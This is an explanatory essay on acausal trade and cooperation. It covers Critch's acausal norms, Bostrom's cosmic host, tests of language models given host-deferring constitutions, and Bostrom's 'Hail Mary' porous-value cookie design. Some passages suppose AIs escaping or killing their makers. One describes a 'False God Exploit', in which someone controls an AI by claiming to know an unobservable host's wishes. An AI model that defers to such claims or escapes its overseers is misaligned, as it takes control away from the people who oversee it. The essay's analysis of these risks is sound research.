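Under a compromise, a threatener's share depends on what the agents suppose would happen without a deal. In another of Treutlein's examples, two players get 3 each if they serve only themselves. One of them can cut the other's payoff from 3 to −3, at a cost of only 1 to himself. If the players bargain from what they would get by serving themselves, the Nash solution gives them 4 each. If they bargain from the threat, the threatener gets 4.75 and his victim 2.5, which is less than she would have had with no deal. (Treutlein prints 5.5 and 2.75, which are the gains measured from the threat.)

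Treutlein proves that a compromise based on threats can also be a dependency equilibrium, because players may hold beliefs that support it. He still thinks threats should matter even less to ECL than to ordinary bargaining, since nobody makes an explicit threat and rational agents should refuse to be coerced. But the outcome without cooperation can't always serve as the baseline for measuring gains, because sometimes every stable agreement leaves somebody worse off than that outcome, as Kim's case suggests. The agents then need another baseline and have to agree on it without contact.

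ECL also gives an agent a reason not to make threats. If her choice is evidence about what similar reasoners do, then threatening others is evidence that others are threatening her. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds: Potential Objections* tentatively suggests that commitment races make little sense within ECL. It also observes that an agent in ECL, unlike one in classic acausal trade, doesn't usually want to check whether her partner is cooperating. This reason not to threaten applies only to agents who think their choices are linked to their victims' choices. A threatener that follows CDT, or that believes nobody reasons as it does, lacks it.

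## Are there general norms that most distant agents would reward?

Most distant agents might reward a few general norms, such as not entering another civilisation's territory without its consent, but nobody has good evidence that they do. The idea is attractive because trading with a particular agent requires guessing what it wants and which compromise it has chosen. If most agents endorse the same rules, someone can follow those rules without knowing who the agents are.

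### Producing what many civilisations value

Stories about acausal trade usually involve two civilisations, one making beautiful paperclips because the other values them, and the other giving some animals happy lives in return. In *Acausal normalcy* (2023), Critch argued that a civilisation does better to work out what the "acausal economy" as a whole values and produce that, because many civilisations will then reward it simultaneously.

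Suppose I can spend 1 unit on paperclips, which one distant civilisation wants enough to give me 3 units in return. Or I can spend it on something that 200 civilisations value, each of which gives me 0.02. The second choice brings in 4 units. It is also safer, because if I am wrong about one civilisation I lose 0.02 instead of 3.

But each of the 200 benefits whether or not it pays. If one stopped paying, I would still receive 3.98 and keep making paperclips, so each does better by letting the others pay, unless it thinks its choice is linked to theirs. One-to-one deals don't have this problem, because the only customer knows that no paperclips will be made unless it pays.

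Critch also thought that civilisations help decide what this economy values or tolerates. They can agree not to make deals that harm outsiders, like the one in which Ian and Jo gained at Kim's expense, and they can refuse some kinds of trade. If 160 of my 200 customers refuse to reward anything made by harming a third party, I receive only 0.8 for such a product, which doesn't cover its cost.

According to Critch, humanity has long been working out such norms, very approximately, under the name of moral philosophy. A philosopher asks what beings who reflect on how to behave should conclude when each knows the others are asking the same question. Critch argued that this reasoning, though it sounds circular, can reach an answer in a few steps, as Payor's lemma does for a group deciding whether to cooperate. A reviewer of his post doubted that proofs were the right model, partly because the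 known results barely extend beyond simple games.

### Respecting boundaries

Critch's main candidate for a widely shared norm is respect for boundaries. A boundary is whatever roughly separates one region from another, such as a cell membrane, a person's skin, a garden fence, a firewall or a national border. Respecting a boundary means crossing it only with the consent of whoever is on the other side. Under this norm, aliens should get our consent before visiting Earth, and distant civilisations should get it before filling our region with copies of themselves or their ideas. A being that threatened people through their own reasoning would arguably break the norm, because it would be changing their plans without their consent.

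Critch contrasted "get my consent before entering my home" with a rule about copying each season's fashions. Many people feel that the rule about homes is more important, and he attributed this to the rule being about a boundary. Boundaries such as fences and skin exist regardless of anyone's tastes, so someone who thinks of a rule about them can easily imagine many others thinking of the same one. Strangers who can't communicate are therefore more likely to settle on such a rule.

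He left the full argument for another occasion, and the reviewer found the idea plausible but unsupported by any compelling mathematical model. A commenter thought it simpler to talk about preferences. People care much more about keeping others out of their homes than about whether others wear clothes they like, and that may be the only difference between the two cases. If so, the norm would appeal less to beings with other preferences, such as minds that routinely merge with one another.

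The reviewer also warned that norms might depend on facts about the cosmos that we don't know. For example, if most civilisations had some reason to hate logarithmic spirals, there would be a norm against them that we were breaking without knowing it. Critch had suggested that civilisations would probably want the norms to be discoverable in the time available, since everyone has to discover them. This is reasonable for rules meant to influence us, because a demand we can't work out gives us no reason to act. But civilisations might reward only those advanced enough to work out the rules, and ignore everyone else.

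### Why the norms would not make AI safe

Critch denied that acausal norms would solve the problem of AI safety. People often treat each other badly even when they know better, and he strongly suspected that AI systems would not automatically discover and obey the norms. A commenter compared the years before superintelligence to a time of ruinous trades, when the rules of settled civilisations would have little effect. Critch agreed, and thought humanity was quite likely to destroy itself with AI fairly soon.

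He tried to reassure readers who feared that the norms might forbid a species to preserve itself. He argued that most species that exist want to exist, so they would not have agreed to such a rule. However, an AI that has killed its makers also exists and wants to keep existing, and the argument gives it no reason to support a rule that would have protected them.

Even an AI that obeyed the norms might not be kind to people. The usual argument for being kind to others is that they will be kind in return, but the reviewer pointed out that this matters less to an agent with little to fear from them. It is also unclear whether the norms would protect humans. We may not be advanced enough to count, or our treatment of animals may already have marked us as defectors whom others can treat the same way.

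### Norms or one merged utility function?

Wei Dai, who originated UDT, asked why civilisations would settle on a collection of norms rather than each working out its ultimate values, writing them as a utility function and merging it with everyone else's. He did not claim to know which was more likely.

Critch replied that merging is risky and needs rules. The parties must choose whether to add or multiply their utilities, and decide how to treat anyone who has altered itself to have exaggerated preferences. Multiplying, as the Nash solution does, gives nobody an advantage for caring more about everything, but a party can still gain by changing how its utility grows with its share. If two civilisations divide 100 units and each values every unit equally, each gets 50. If one makes its utility grow with the square of its share, it gets 66.7, so the parties would still need to agree on which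 preferences count.

A merged function will also last only if no group of civilisations would do better by merging among themselves. Critch concluded that rules about boundaries are more basic than the function they produce. His reply shows that some norms have to come before a merger, but not that they would replace it. Civilisations might agree on a few rules and then merge, in which case a newcomer would still have to guess the merged function.

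Dai's other objection was that most agents in the acausal economy may be unaligned AIs. If civilisations like ours usually lose control of the AI they build, most of these agents could have goals their makers did not intend, and human moral philosophy would be a poor guide to what they value. Critch's reply did not address this point. Another commenter expected that the agents that expand most aggressively would control the most resources and so have the most to trade.

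On the EA Forum copy of the post, a commenter suggested that the only partners that matter are those that honestly try to work out the norms and follow them. That would exclude AIs that reward nobody, but an AI that wants paperclips could still be willing to trade. It might support respect for boundaries, because it would lose from being invaded. The norm would protect the AI's territory from outsiders, but it might do nothing for the people living there.

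### Bostrom's cosmic host

Bostrom's draft paper *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024) begins with the idea of a "cosmic host", the entity or set of entities whose preferences and agreements dominate the cosmos, including any universes besides our own. The host's members might be galactic civilisations, simulators, superintelligent AIs or gods.

Bostrom thinks a host probably exists, because there are several ways it could. If we live in a simulation, somebody is running it. Astronomical observations support an infinite or extremely large universe, and some physical theories imply many universes. Humans could also create a member of the host by building a superintelligence.

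The host may be unable to act directly in our region, but if we care about what happens in places it does control, it could influence us by making its behaviour there depend on its forecast of ours. One member of the host might also want us to behave in a certain way because another member will respond to our behaviour. An earlier draft, *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics* (Bostrom 2022), compares our position to that of a worker whom only a junior manager can reward. The worker still has reason to learn what the senior manager wants, since that affects how the junior manager will respond.

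The members might come to agree on norms by developing similar values as they advance, meeting in space, or modelling one another's choices to coordinate. Even enemies might support a common rule, just as two countries at war might both wish someone could stop them. Bostrom allows that the members may instead work at cross-purposes, in which case the host would exist but there might be no norms to follow.

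### Reasons to defer to the host

We have a prudential reason to follow the host's norms if its response to us affects our interests. Bostrom also offers three moral reasons:

- **The norms may be part of morality.** In *Base Camp*, a community's moral norms are a slightly idealised version of the praise and blame its members actually hand out. Communities sit inside larger ones, from a family up to humanity, and the host's norms would be at the top.
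- **We may owe the host some consideration.** If everyone else in a sleeping compartment has asked to keep the window open, you may have a moral reason to leave it open even if you are strong enough to get your way.
- **The host may know better.** If there are objective moral truths, a young species with a troubled history is unlikely to know them better than beings who surpass it in almost every other kind of knowledge.

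These reasons are weaker for a host that simply imposes its will. Obeying it might still be prudent, but power alone doesn't entitle it to the consideration we owe to fellow passengers. The passengers have also told us what they want. Bostrom acknowledges that without a message from the host, we may be able to learn its moral opinions only through our own thinking. He recommends imagining how a disinterested observer would see a dispute, or what moral views beings with a different evolutionary history might reach.

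### What the host might want

In the 2022 draft, Bostrom thinks we can guess at least some of the norms. He thinks we should avoid harming things here that the host probably cares about, and help others to cooperate for mutual benefit. We should also be modest, willing to learn, and not too insistent on having our own way. Finally, we should secure resources and later place them under the control of cosmic norms. He adds, with a question mark, that this might mean preventing existential catastrophes and building AI.

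His example of everyday cooperation is saving a bumblebee that has strayed into your house. He doesn't think this commits you to multiplying the value of a bee's life by the number of bees you could save and then devoting your life to saving them. If cosmic cooperation has even a small chance of working, he thinks it deserves some investment. Keeping the investment small avoids the extreme demands that tiny probabilities can seem to justify, but he leaves open how his approach handles Pascal's mugging.

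Such general advice helps little when the host's members disagree. Bostrom lists several ways they might count votes, including by civilisation and by energy. Suppose 99 civilisations each use 1 unit of energy and one uses 1,000. The largest has 1% of the votes if each civilisation gets one vote, and 91% if votes are proportional to energy. Bostrom says we shouldn't insist on whichever system seems fairest to us, but he has no way to find out which one the host uses.

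### Building a good cosmic citizen

Bostrom concludes that any superintelligence we build should be a "good cosmic citizen", one that respects the host's norms and contributes to its members' welfare. It could keep some resources for its own purposes, as far as those norms allow.

He also argues that the host may want us to build a superintelligence. We now know little about the norms and can hardly affect anything beyond the surface of one planet. A superintelligence could work out the norms better and do far more to carry them out. If it were aligned with the host and concluded that the host preferred it not to exist, it would shut itself down, which would limit the harm from building it. This safeguard applies only if we align it with wishes we can't observe.

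The host might therefore dislike delays that make it much more likely that nobody ever builds a superintelligence. Bostrom compares a leading developer that pauses for six months to check its safety measures with a six-month global moratorium. The developer's pause is self-limiting because its rivals will eventually catch up, but a moratorium might last longer than planned because public hostility and the agencies enforcing it could both grow stronger. Bostrom is much less sure whether a delay would produce a superintelligence that the host liked better, and he doesn't present the paper as a complete assessment of what to do.

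The host's interests could also conflict with ours. Human wants are fairly easy to satisfy, since most people would prefer the certain use of one galaxy to a 1% chance of using 100. An AI with human values might therefore leave plenty for others, which gives the host a reason to want us to solve alignment. But Bostrom accepts that the host may prefer us to fail if most of its members are AIs that escaped their makers' control and such failures tend to produce the same goal everywhere. Anyone who follows the host's norms for moral reasons would then have to decide whether to respect that preference too.

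### Would aliens care, or reason as we do?

A LessWrong critic has described the cosmic host argument as a ladder of assumptions: advanced civilisations are rational in some recognisable sense, they coordinate over vast distances, they have stable preferences about the cosmos as a whole, we have reason to follow those preferences, and a superintelligence can discover them. If each of these five assumptions had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be about 33%. At 50% each, it would be about 3%.

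Some civilisations may not want to influence anyone. They might hide because they think contact is dangerous, refuse on principle to interfere, or lie dormant for billions of years until a colder universe makes computing more efficient. Armstrong and Anders Sandberg have argued that expansion is still likely, because a splinter group can leave even if the rest of its society wants to stay. But if only a minority of advanced civilisations try to influence others, their preferences are less representative of advanced civilisations as a whole. It might still be prudent to follow those preferences, since the other civilisations offer no rewards.

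There is also little evidence that aliens would reason as we do. The astronomer Charles Lineweaver argues that evolution does not tend to produce human-like intelligence. Dolphins and octopuses are intelligent, but neither has developed technology such as radio telescopes. This lack of evidence matters most where civilisations never meet, because they could agree on norms only by reasoning in similar ways or predicting one another accurately.

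The critic nevertheless proposes a few norms that might suit many kinds of mind, including keeping one's beliefs accurate, giving some weight to every being that matters morally, preventing extreme suffering first and avoiding irreversible losses. The critic means them for reflective, cooperative agents that care about what happens across the universe, and so assumes much of the agreement that needs explaining.

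### Tests on language models

The same critic tested whether language models would favour the host's preferences if a prompt told them to take the host seriously. *ECL-pilled models write constitutions for ASI* (2026) reports the results. The prompts contained "constitutions", documents of principles for a future superintelligence. Language models wrote these by playing six delegates with different ethical outlooks, who amended a set of ordinary AI principles. The delegates, listed on the project's website, *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*, included a Kantian, a consequentialist and one who represented acausal norms.

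The models then faced 30 scenarios based on science fiction, fantasy and indigenous myths. In each, they chose between human welfare, reducing suffering and the host's preferences. Without a constitution, Gemini 3 Pro chose the host's preferences 18% of the time. With a constitution that gave the host a 90% chance of existing, it did so 35% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6's rate started at 7% and changed by only 3 percentage points, while GPT-5.1 became less likely to choose the host's preferences.

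Another constitution left out aliens and simulations but kept the idea of choosing policies that similar agents could all adopt. Gemini 3 Pro moved even further towards the host's preferences, by 25 points. This suggests that it was responding to the decision theory and not just to the mentions of aliens and simulations. But this constitution also left out a rule giving absolute priority to preventing severe suffering, which may account for some of the difference.

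Most tests used only three runs, or 90 answers, so Gemini's 17-point change amounts to about 15 answers and Opus 4.6's to about three. Language models also wrote the scenarios. The tests therefore give some evidence of how these models, which newer ones have since replaced, respond to a prompt, but no evidence that a host exists or that a superintelligence could discover its norms.

In longer conversations, the models were better at criticising Bostrom's idea than at defending it. One copy of Claude Opus 4.1, instructed to be slightly more sympathetic to the idea than its partner, had given up by about the 24th turn. Opus 4.1 also objected that the host combines distant aliens with simulators, although the reasons for deferring to each would be very different. A Gemini model raised the "False God Exploit": if an AI defers to a host that it can't observe, anyone who persuades it that they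 know the host's wishes can control the AI.

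## Could an AI be given goals that many distant agents can trade with?

Designers could in principle give an AI a goal that distant agents can satisfy with very few resources, so that almost any of them could trade with it. Bostrom (2014), in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, worked out the most detailed design of this kind, as a fallback in case nobody learns in time how to give a superintelligence human values. The design depends on acausal trade being common and on some distant AIs caring about humans. Some of its safeguards would be hard to program, and others may not work.

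### A fallback if human values are too hard to specify

Programmers could probably write a goal such as "calculate as many digits of π as possible", but a superintelligence that pursued it is unlikely to be safe. They would prefer it to act on humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, the goal that Roko's imagined AI was supposed to have, but Bostrom judged this far beyond anyone's ability to code. If they tried and failed, they might produce an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips, and it would use up everything humanity could otherwise have had.

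Bostrom calls his alternative a "Hail Mary", after the long, desperate pass in American football. The AI's makers would give it a goal that led it to follow other AIs that might exist elsewhere. If some of those AIs had values close to ours, the result could be much better than a universe of paperclips. The Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre that Bostrom directed, presented the idea as a fallback in case people needed a solution before they were confident of having a good one.

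In the original version, the AI copies the physical structures that it believes alien superintelligences would build. It can't know exactly what they would build, so it needs a way to measure how close an approximation is. To us, a large human is more like a small human than like a cylinder of the large human's size and mass, but the cylinder may be closer by a crude physical measure. The programmers would also have to express basic concepts such as space, time and matter in code.

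A later version avoids these problems by having the AI do what alien superintelligences would tell it to do if asked. Our AI imagines an alien AI receiving a message that describes our AI's situation and requests a program to run. Nobody sends the message, because our AI only has to predict the reply. The alien might reply with a program that served its own wishes or one that carried out humanity's considered wishes, and it could write the second far better than we could. Our AI could also keep many aliens' programs securely confined and let them negotiate a joint proposal. But the programmers would have to define a superintelligent agent well enough for the AI to find one in its model of the world. They would also have to define what that agent would do in a situation it never faces.

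In a simpler variant, the AI looks for real signals, or "beacons", that aliens have created because they expect AIs like ours to search for them. Those aliens wouldn't know who lives on Earth, so they might be unable to help particular people. They might also waste resources competing to build more beacons.

*Superintelligence 21*, a 2015 online discussion of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, includes two objections to the general approach. If every civilisation told its AI to follow other AIs, none of them would have values for the rest to follow. One participant thought the AIs might use local facts, such as how much energy remained within reach, to decide which of them should choose for themselves. Another worried that the easiest and most accurate way to predict an alien civilisation would be to simulate its members' minds, which could harm the simulated people. This participant preferred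 an AI that worked out what humanity would have built if it had taken AI safety more seriously and waited a few hundred years, but suspected this condition would be hard to formalise.

### The cookie

Bostrom's newer design uses a porous value, a goal that an agent cannot satisfy alone but that many other agents can each satisfy in part using few resources. He compares it to a sponge, which takes up a lot of space but leaves room inside for other things. In his main example, the AI wants at least one "cookie" in every Hubble volume, a region about the size of the observable universe. A cookie is a small object, such as a particular data file, that a superintelligence can make with almost no resources.

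Our AI can make a cookie in its own region, but a second one there would add nothing. To get cookies elsewhere, it has to offer distant superintelligences some influence over what it does. An alien AI that wanted to help humans could use that influence to have our AI look after them. The alien AI provides the cookie, which is a file, and our AI, which knows who lives on Earth, provides the help.

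Matolcsi's proposal for protecting humans from an unaligned AI requires far more resources than Bostrom's, because survivors in other worlds have to give that AI whole planets. But those survivors can bargain with an AI that nobody prepared for trade, while Bostrom's designers have to install the porous value before they lose control of the AI.

Bostrom also saw a moral reason for the design. It might be decent to give other civilisations' AIs some influence over ours, and doing so might make them more likely to do the same. He later made a similar argument about a cosmic host.

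A good cookie recipe has to meet five requirements:

- A superintelligence can make the cookie cheaply.
- We can program the recipe easily.
- Another human-level civilisation would have difficulty discovering it.
- Another superintelligence could discover it easily.
- Cookies seldom arise as a by-product of something else.

The third requirement excludes civilisations that might make cookies by accident or have little to offer in return. Bostrom would drop it if the definition counted only cookies made by superintelligences.

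The aliens would not need to know the recipe exactly. Bostrom points out that a superintelligence could easily make a septillion (10²⁴) different files if each took no more resources to make than a floppy disk. That is enough to try every combination of about 80 bits. But a million-bit file has far more possible combinations, so the aliens would have to work out nearly all of its contents by reasoning. The recipe therefore has to be a focal choice for superintelligences but obscure to people, even though people have to choose it. It might be the answer to a calculation that we can write down but can't carry out, though the aliens would still have to guess which calculation.

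### Combining cookies with another goal

The designers could mix a porous value into whatever goal they would otherwise choose. Let U₁ be that other goal, and let U₂ be a number from 0 to 1 that measures the porous value, such as the fraction of alien AIs that have made a cookie. The AI then maximises

U = U₁(1 + γU₂) + εU₂ if U₁ is zero or more,

U = U₁(1 + γ − γU₂) + εU₂ if U₁ is negative.

The weight γ determines how much cookies matter. Multiplying keeps them important however large U₁ is. If U₁ counts galaxies full of paperclips and γ is 0.1, all the cookies in existence increase the AI's utility by 10%, whether it has a thousand galaxies or a billion. If the designers added U₂ to U₁ instead, those cookies would be worth only one galaxy. Without the tiny number ε, the product would be zero whenever U₁ is zero, and the AI would then have no reason to care about cookies.

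Negative values need a separate formula because multiplying a negative number by a larger factor makes it more negative. If U₁ were −100, the first formula would lower U from −100 to −110 as cookies spread, so the AI would try to prevent them. The second formula raises U from −110 to −100 as cookies spread.

Bostrom considers a case in which the designers aim for humanity's considered wishes but end up with a paperclip maximiser that controls 10¹¹ galaxies. Suppose γ is 0.1 and no alien would make a cookie without a trade. The AI's utility is then 10¹¹. If it gives up x galaxies and 1% of alien AIs make cookies in return, its utility is (10¹¹ − x) × 1.001, so it should be willing to give up to about 10⁸ galaxies. The December 2014 text gives 10⁹, ten times too many for a γ of 0.1.

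He then assumes that the aliens capture only 1% of the gains from trade, that only 1% of them have any human-friendly values, and that these values have only 1% of the decision-making power within that group.

| Galaxies | By the formula | As printed |
|---|---|---|
| The AI would give up at most | 100 million | 1 billion |
| The aliens get 1% of that | 1 million | 10 million |
| Aliens with some friendly values get 1% of that | 10,000 | 100,000 |
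| Humans get 1% of that | 100 | 1,000 |

The correction leaves humans with 100 galaxies instead of 1,000. This hardly weakens the argument, because Bostrom's point is that some human values need few resources to satisfy. The three 1% figures are illustrations, and nobody has estimated the real ones, but the conclusion can hold with much lower figures. If each were one in a million, humans would still get about ten stars, assuming 100 billion stars per galaxy, though they would get nothing if no alien cared about them.

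The formula also limits how much the designers lose by including the fallback if U₁ turns out to be exactly what they wanted. The AI would give up at most one eleventh of its galaxies, or about 9%, even to go from no cookies to a cookie from every alien AI.

One weakness is that the result depends on where U₁ is zero. Adding a constant to an ordinary utility function doesn't change an agent's preferences, but it does here because the formula involves multiplication. If U₁ were the number of galaxies plus 9 × 10¹¹, the same paperclip maximiser would give up about 10⁹ galaxies for the same cookies. If U₁ were zero at the best outcome the AI could reach and negative everywhere else, it would give up almost nothing. The zero point therefore matters as much as γ, and if the designers have failed to specify U₁ correctly, they may not know where it is.

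### How to count cookies

U₂ can't simply be the fraction of Hubble volumes that contain a cookie. If only one volume in 10²⁰⁰ contained a superintelligence, the aliens together could change U₂ by at most 10⁻²⁰⁰. That change would be worth 10⁻¹⁹⁰ of a galaxy to an AI with 10¹¹ galaxies. This is far less than an atom, so the AI would ignore cookies.

Using the fraction of superintelligences that make a cookie solves this problem, since the fraction doesn't depend on how rare superintelligences are. But it rewards alien AIs for copying themselves. If there are 100 alien AIs and one makes 900 copies of itself, its share of the total rises from 1% to about 90%. The others would have reason to copy themselves too, and Bostrom feared that together they might use up as many resources competing for influence as the influence was worth.

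His remedy is an origin filter, which counts a superintelligence only if no other superintelligence caused it to exist, so copies add nothing. An alien could still increase its share by preventing other AIs from arising, though it could seldom do this far away. Our own AI would have a similar incentive, because it could raise the fraction by preventing AIs that would refuse to make cookies. Bostrom suggests also excluding any AI that ours could have affected, including by allowing or preventing its creation. This makes it slightly more likely that no AI qualifies, in which case the porous value has no effect, but he thinks that might be better than a more harmful incentive.

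### Too many makers and too many customers

If too many aliens make cookies, each gets too little in return. Suppose our AI has influence worth 1 million units to give away, and making a cookie uses up 0.001 units. If a billion aliens each make one, each receives 0.001 units, which only replaces what it used. Bostrom therefore gives the AI a "catchment area" outside which it doesn't care about cookies. He prefers to define this area as the N closest AIs, because nobody knows how common AIs are, which makes it hard to choose the size of a region. If N is 1,000 and all of them make a cookie, each receives 1,000 units. Closeness could include similarity to our AI as well as distance.

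This works only if aliens can tell whether they are in the catchment area. If a billion of them have no idea, each has a one in a million chance of receiving 1,000 units, which is worth 0.001 units on average. That is the same as without the limit, so they would make just as many cookies.

A different problem arises if many civilisations build AIs that want cookies. Distant superintelligences may then make so many kinds that the one our AI wants will exist whether or not it trades, so our AI could have its cookies without giving anything in return. If every AI did this, the superintelligences would stop making cookies, so some trade would continue, but Bostrom thought it might be very little.

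He proposes an "exclusivity clause", under which a cookie counts only if an alien made it to trade with our AI in particular. For example, the clause might require that there be one more cookie of type K than there would have been if our AI had valued type K′ instead. The AI would then care only about cookies that depend on its own goals, and not about those made to trade with other agents.

Bostrom noted that the clause requires a definition of what would have happened otherwise, and FDT has a similar gap. Suppose an alien can't observe our AI and makes cookies because it expects AIs from young civilisations to want them. If we imagine changing only our AI's goal, the alien's expectations stay the same and it makes the same cookies, so none of them count. If we imagine changing the goals of all similar AIs, the alien's cookies do count, but it isn't making them for our AI alone.

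### Choosing which aliens to trade with

Designers would prefer to trade with aliens that care about humans, but a filter for human-friendly values would be about as hard to program as the values themselves. Bostrom suggests using simpler features that might correlate with friendliness. For example, if designers thought that AIs modelled on brains were friendlier than AIs produced by genetic algorithms (a claim Bostrom does not endorse), the AI could count only cookies made by the brain-like ones. Another filter might use the time between some milestone in a civilisation's history and the creation of its AI.

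He also explained why one shortcut fails, which is to define the cookie as a file containing the human genome, with some tolerance for variation between people. An AI made by creatures like us could find the genome in its makers' DNA, while other AIs would have too many possible genomes to search.

Suppose there were only 1,000 possible genomes and each civilisation had one at random. With 10 civilisations, probably none of the others would share ours, so nobody else could make our cookie. With a million, about 1,000 would share ours, but about 1,000 would have each of the other genomes too. An alien could then make the cookie for any genome and expect to find customers. A universe large enough to contain our genetic twins therefore also contains customers for almost every other DNA cookie, so the recipe no longer selects for human-like aliens.

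An AI that values things more the earlier they exist would also want to trade, because it would reward AIs that arose before it for having built what it values. But with an ordinary exponential discount rate, it would care almost entirely about the distant past. At 1% a year, it would value something that existed 10,000 years earlier about 10⁴³ times as much. It would therefore focus on very improbable hypotheses about extremely early trading partners, whose values might be unlike ours. Bostrom considered a discount that levels off, but aliens could still spend as much to get the trade as it was worth to them.

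### Utility diversification

Bostrom thought it might be wise to give an AI a mixture of goals even without any trade. He compared this to choosing the AI's prior. Designers could combine several versions of the Solomonoff prior with other priors, including one that favours programs that run quickly and one that allows for a universe no computer could simulate. An AI whose only prior gives a true hypothesis zero probability will never come to believe it, whatever the evidence. If a mixture gives the hypothesis a hundredth of the probability it would have had under the best prior, the AI needs only about seven extra bits of evidence to make up the difference.

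Similarly, if human values need few resources and an AI controls billions of galaxies, giving those values some weight may matter more than making them its only goals. Bostrom would leave out any goal that might be evil. He argued that if the other goals are at worst neutral, the main risk is that they use some of the resources.

The comparison between goals and priors is limited because evidence can correct a poor prior but not a poor set of goals. An AI that gives human values 1% of the weight will keep giving them 1%, whatever it learns. If it maximizes a simple weighted sum and returns don't diminish, human values may even get nothing.

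Mixing goals works better when one thing can satisfy several of them. Suppose the value of the world depends on how many duck-like things it contains, but we don't know whether "duck-like" means walking like a duck or quacking like one. Choosing one meaning at random gives a 50% chance of a worthless universe. An AI that valued both might find a design that did 90% as well on each, so we would be certain to get 90% of the possible value. Bostrom would rather have the AI find out what "duck-like" really means, and recommends the mixture only if nobody can build such an AI.

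He admits that the case for mixing is weaker for values that no amount of resources can satisfy. A hedonistic utilitarian thinks that one more happy mind adds the same value whether 10 or 10 billion already exist, so she loses a galaxy's full value each time one is given to another goal. The mixture might still appeal to her if one use of a galaxy could serve both goals well, or if she thought she owed other civilisations something.

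### Could threateners use the cookie?

An alien that makes a cookie in return for influence is making an offer, not a threat, because it would have no use for a cookie without the trade. But an alien that would have made a cookie anyway could threaten not to make it. The last requirement for a recipe, that cookies seldom arise as by-products, therefore also helps prevent extortion.

An alien might instead threaten to destroy other aliens' cookies, but because U₂ stays between 0 and 1, our AI would give up at most about 9% of its galaxies to save every cookie in existence. A mugger also couldn't increase his leverage by promising ever more cookies. If our AI refused and the alien carried out its threat, the alien would destroy only data files, much as Baumann's threatener would make only a platinum sphere. But unlike a surrogate goal, wanting cookies doesn't draw threats away from U₁.

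A bigger danger is that cruel aliens can make cookies too. In the galaxy example, aliens control what happens in a million galaxies, and human-friendly values get one part in 10,000 of that control, or 100 galaxies. If cruel values get the same share, they also control 100 galaxies. Bostrom assumed that the other aliens were on balance indifferent to humans, and he wouldn't have designers add an evil goal to an AI. But if distant aliens can gain influence by making cookies, the designers no longer decide which goals the AI serves. A plain paperclip maximiser would fill those galaxies with paperclips instead, so someone mainly concerned with preventing suffering might prefer it to an AI that also wants cookies.

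### What the design takes for granted

The formula makes the AI value cookies, but doesn't ensure that it will trade galaxies for them. Under CDT it would keep all its galaxies, so the designers would also have to give it a decision theory that takes predictions of its choices into account. The aliens must also be able to predict whether our AI will trade, although they can't observe it.

Bostrom acknowledged that his design requires acausal trade to tend towards general cooperation. He suggested that any good outcome might require this, with or without a Hail Mary. That seems right if the alternative is a universe full of acausal threats. But if distant agents ignore one another, an AI with human values could still do well, while a paperclip maximiser that wanted cookies would have nobody to trade with.

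The fallback also depends on some civilisations having produced AIs that care about creatures like us. If every civilisation relied on the fallback, their AIs might trade cookies with one another without any of them asking for the makers to be spared. Bostrom hoped that some alien AIs would respect the biological civilisations that superintelligences come from, but he gave no evidence of how many would.

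The safeguards also make the goal harder to install. Bostrom advised using the fewest and simplest concepts possible, but the full design needs definitions of a superintelligence, an independent origin, closeness and what would have happened under different goals. He was writing about a "seed AI" whose programmers could write its utility function directly. Developers now shape the most capable systems largely through training, and no known training method can guarantee that a system will have an exact formula as its goal.

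Oesterheld recommended the less specific approach of ensuring that our descendants cooperate superrationally, since they will be smarter and better at working out how to benefit distant reasoners. This approach needs no cookie, catchment area or exclusivity clause. But an AI that valued only the paperclips it had made itself would gain nothing from distant agents' cooperation. Bostrom designed the porous value partly to give such an AI something to trade for.
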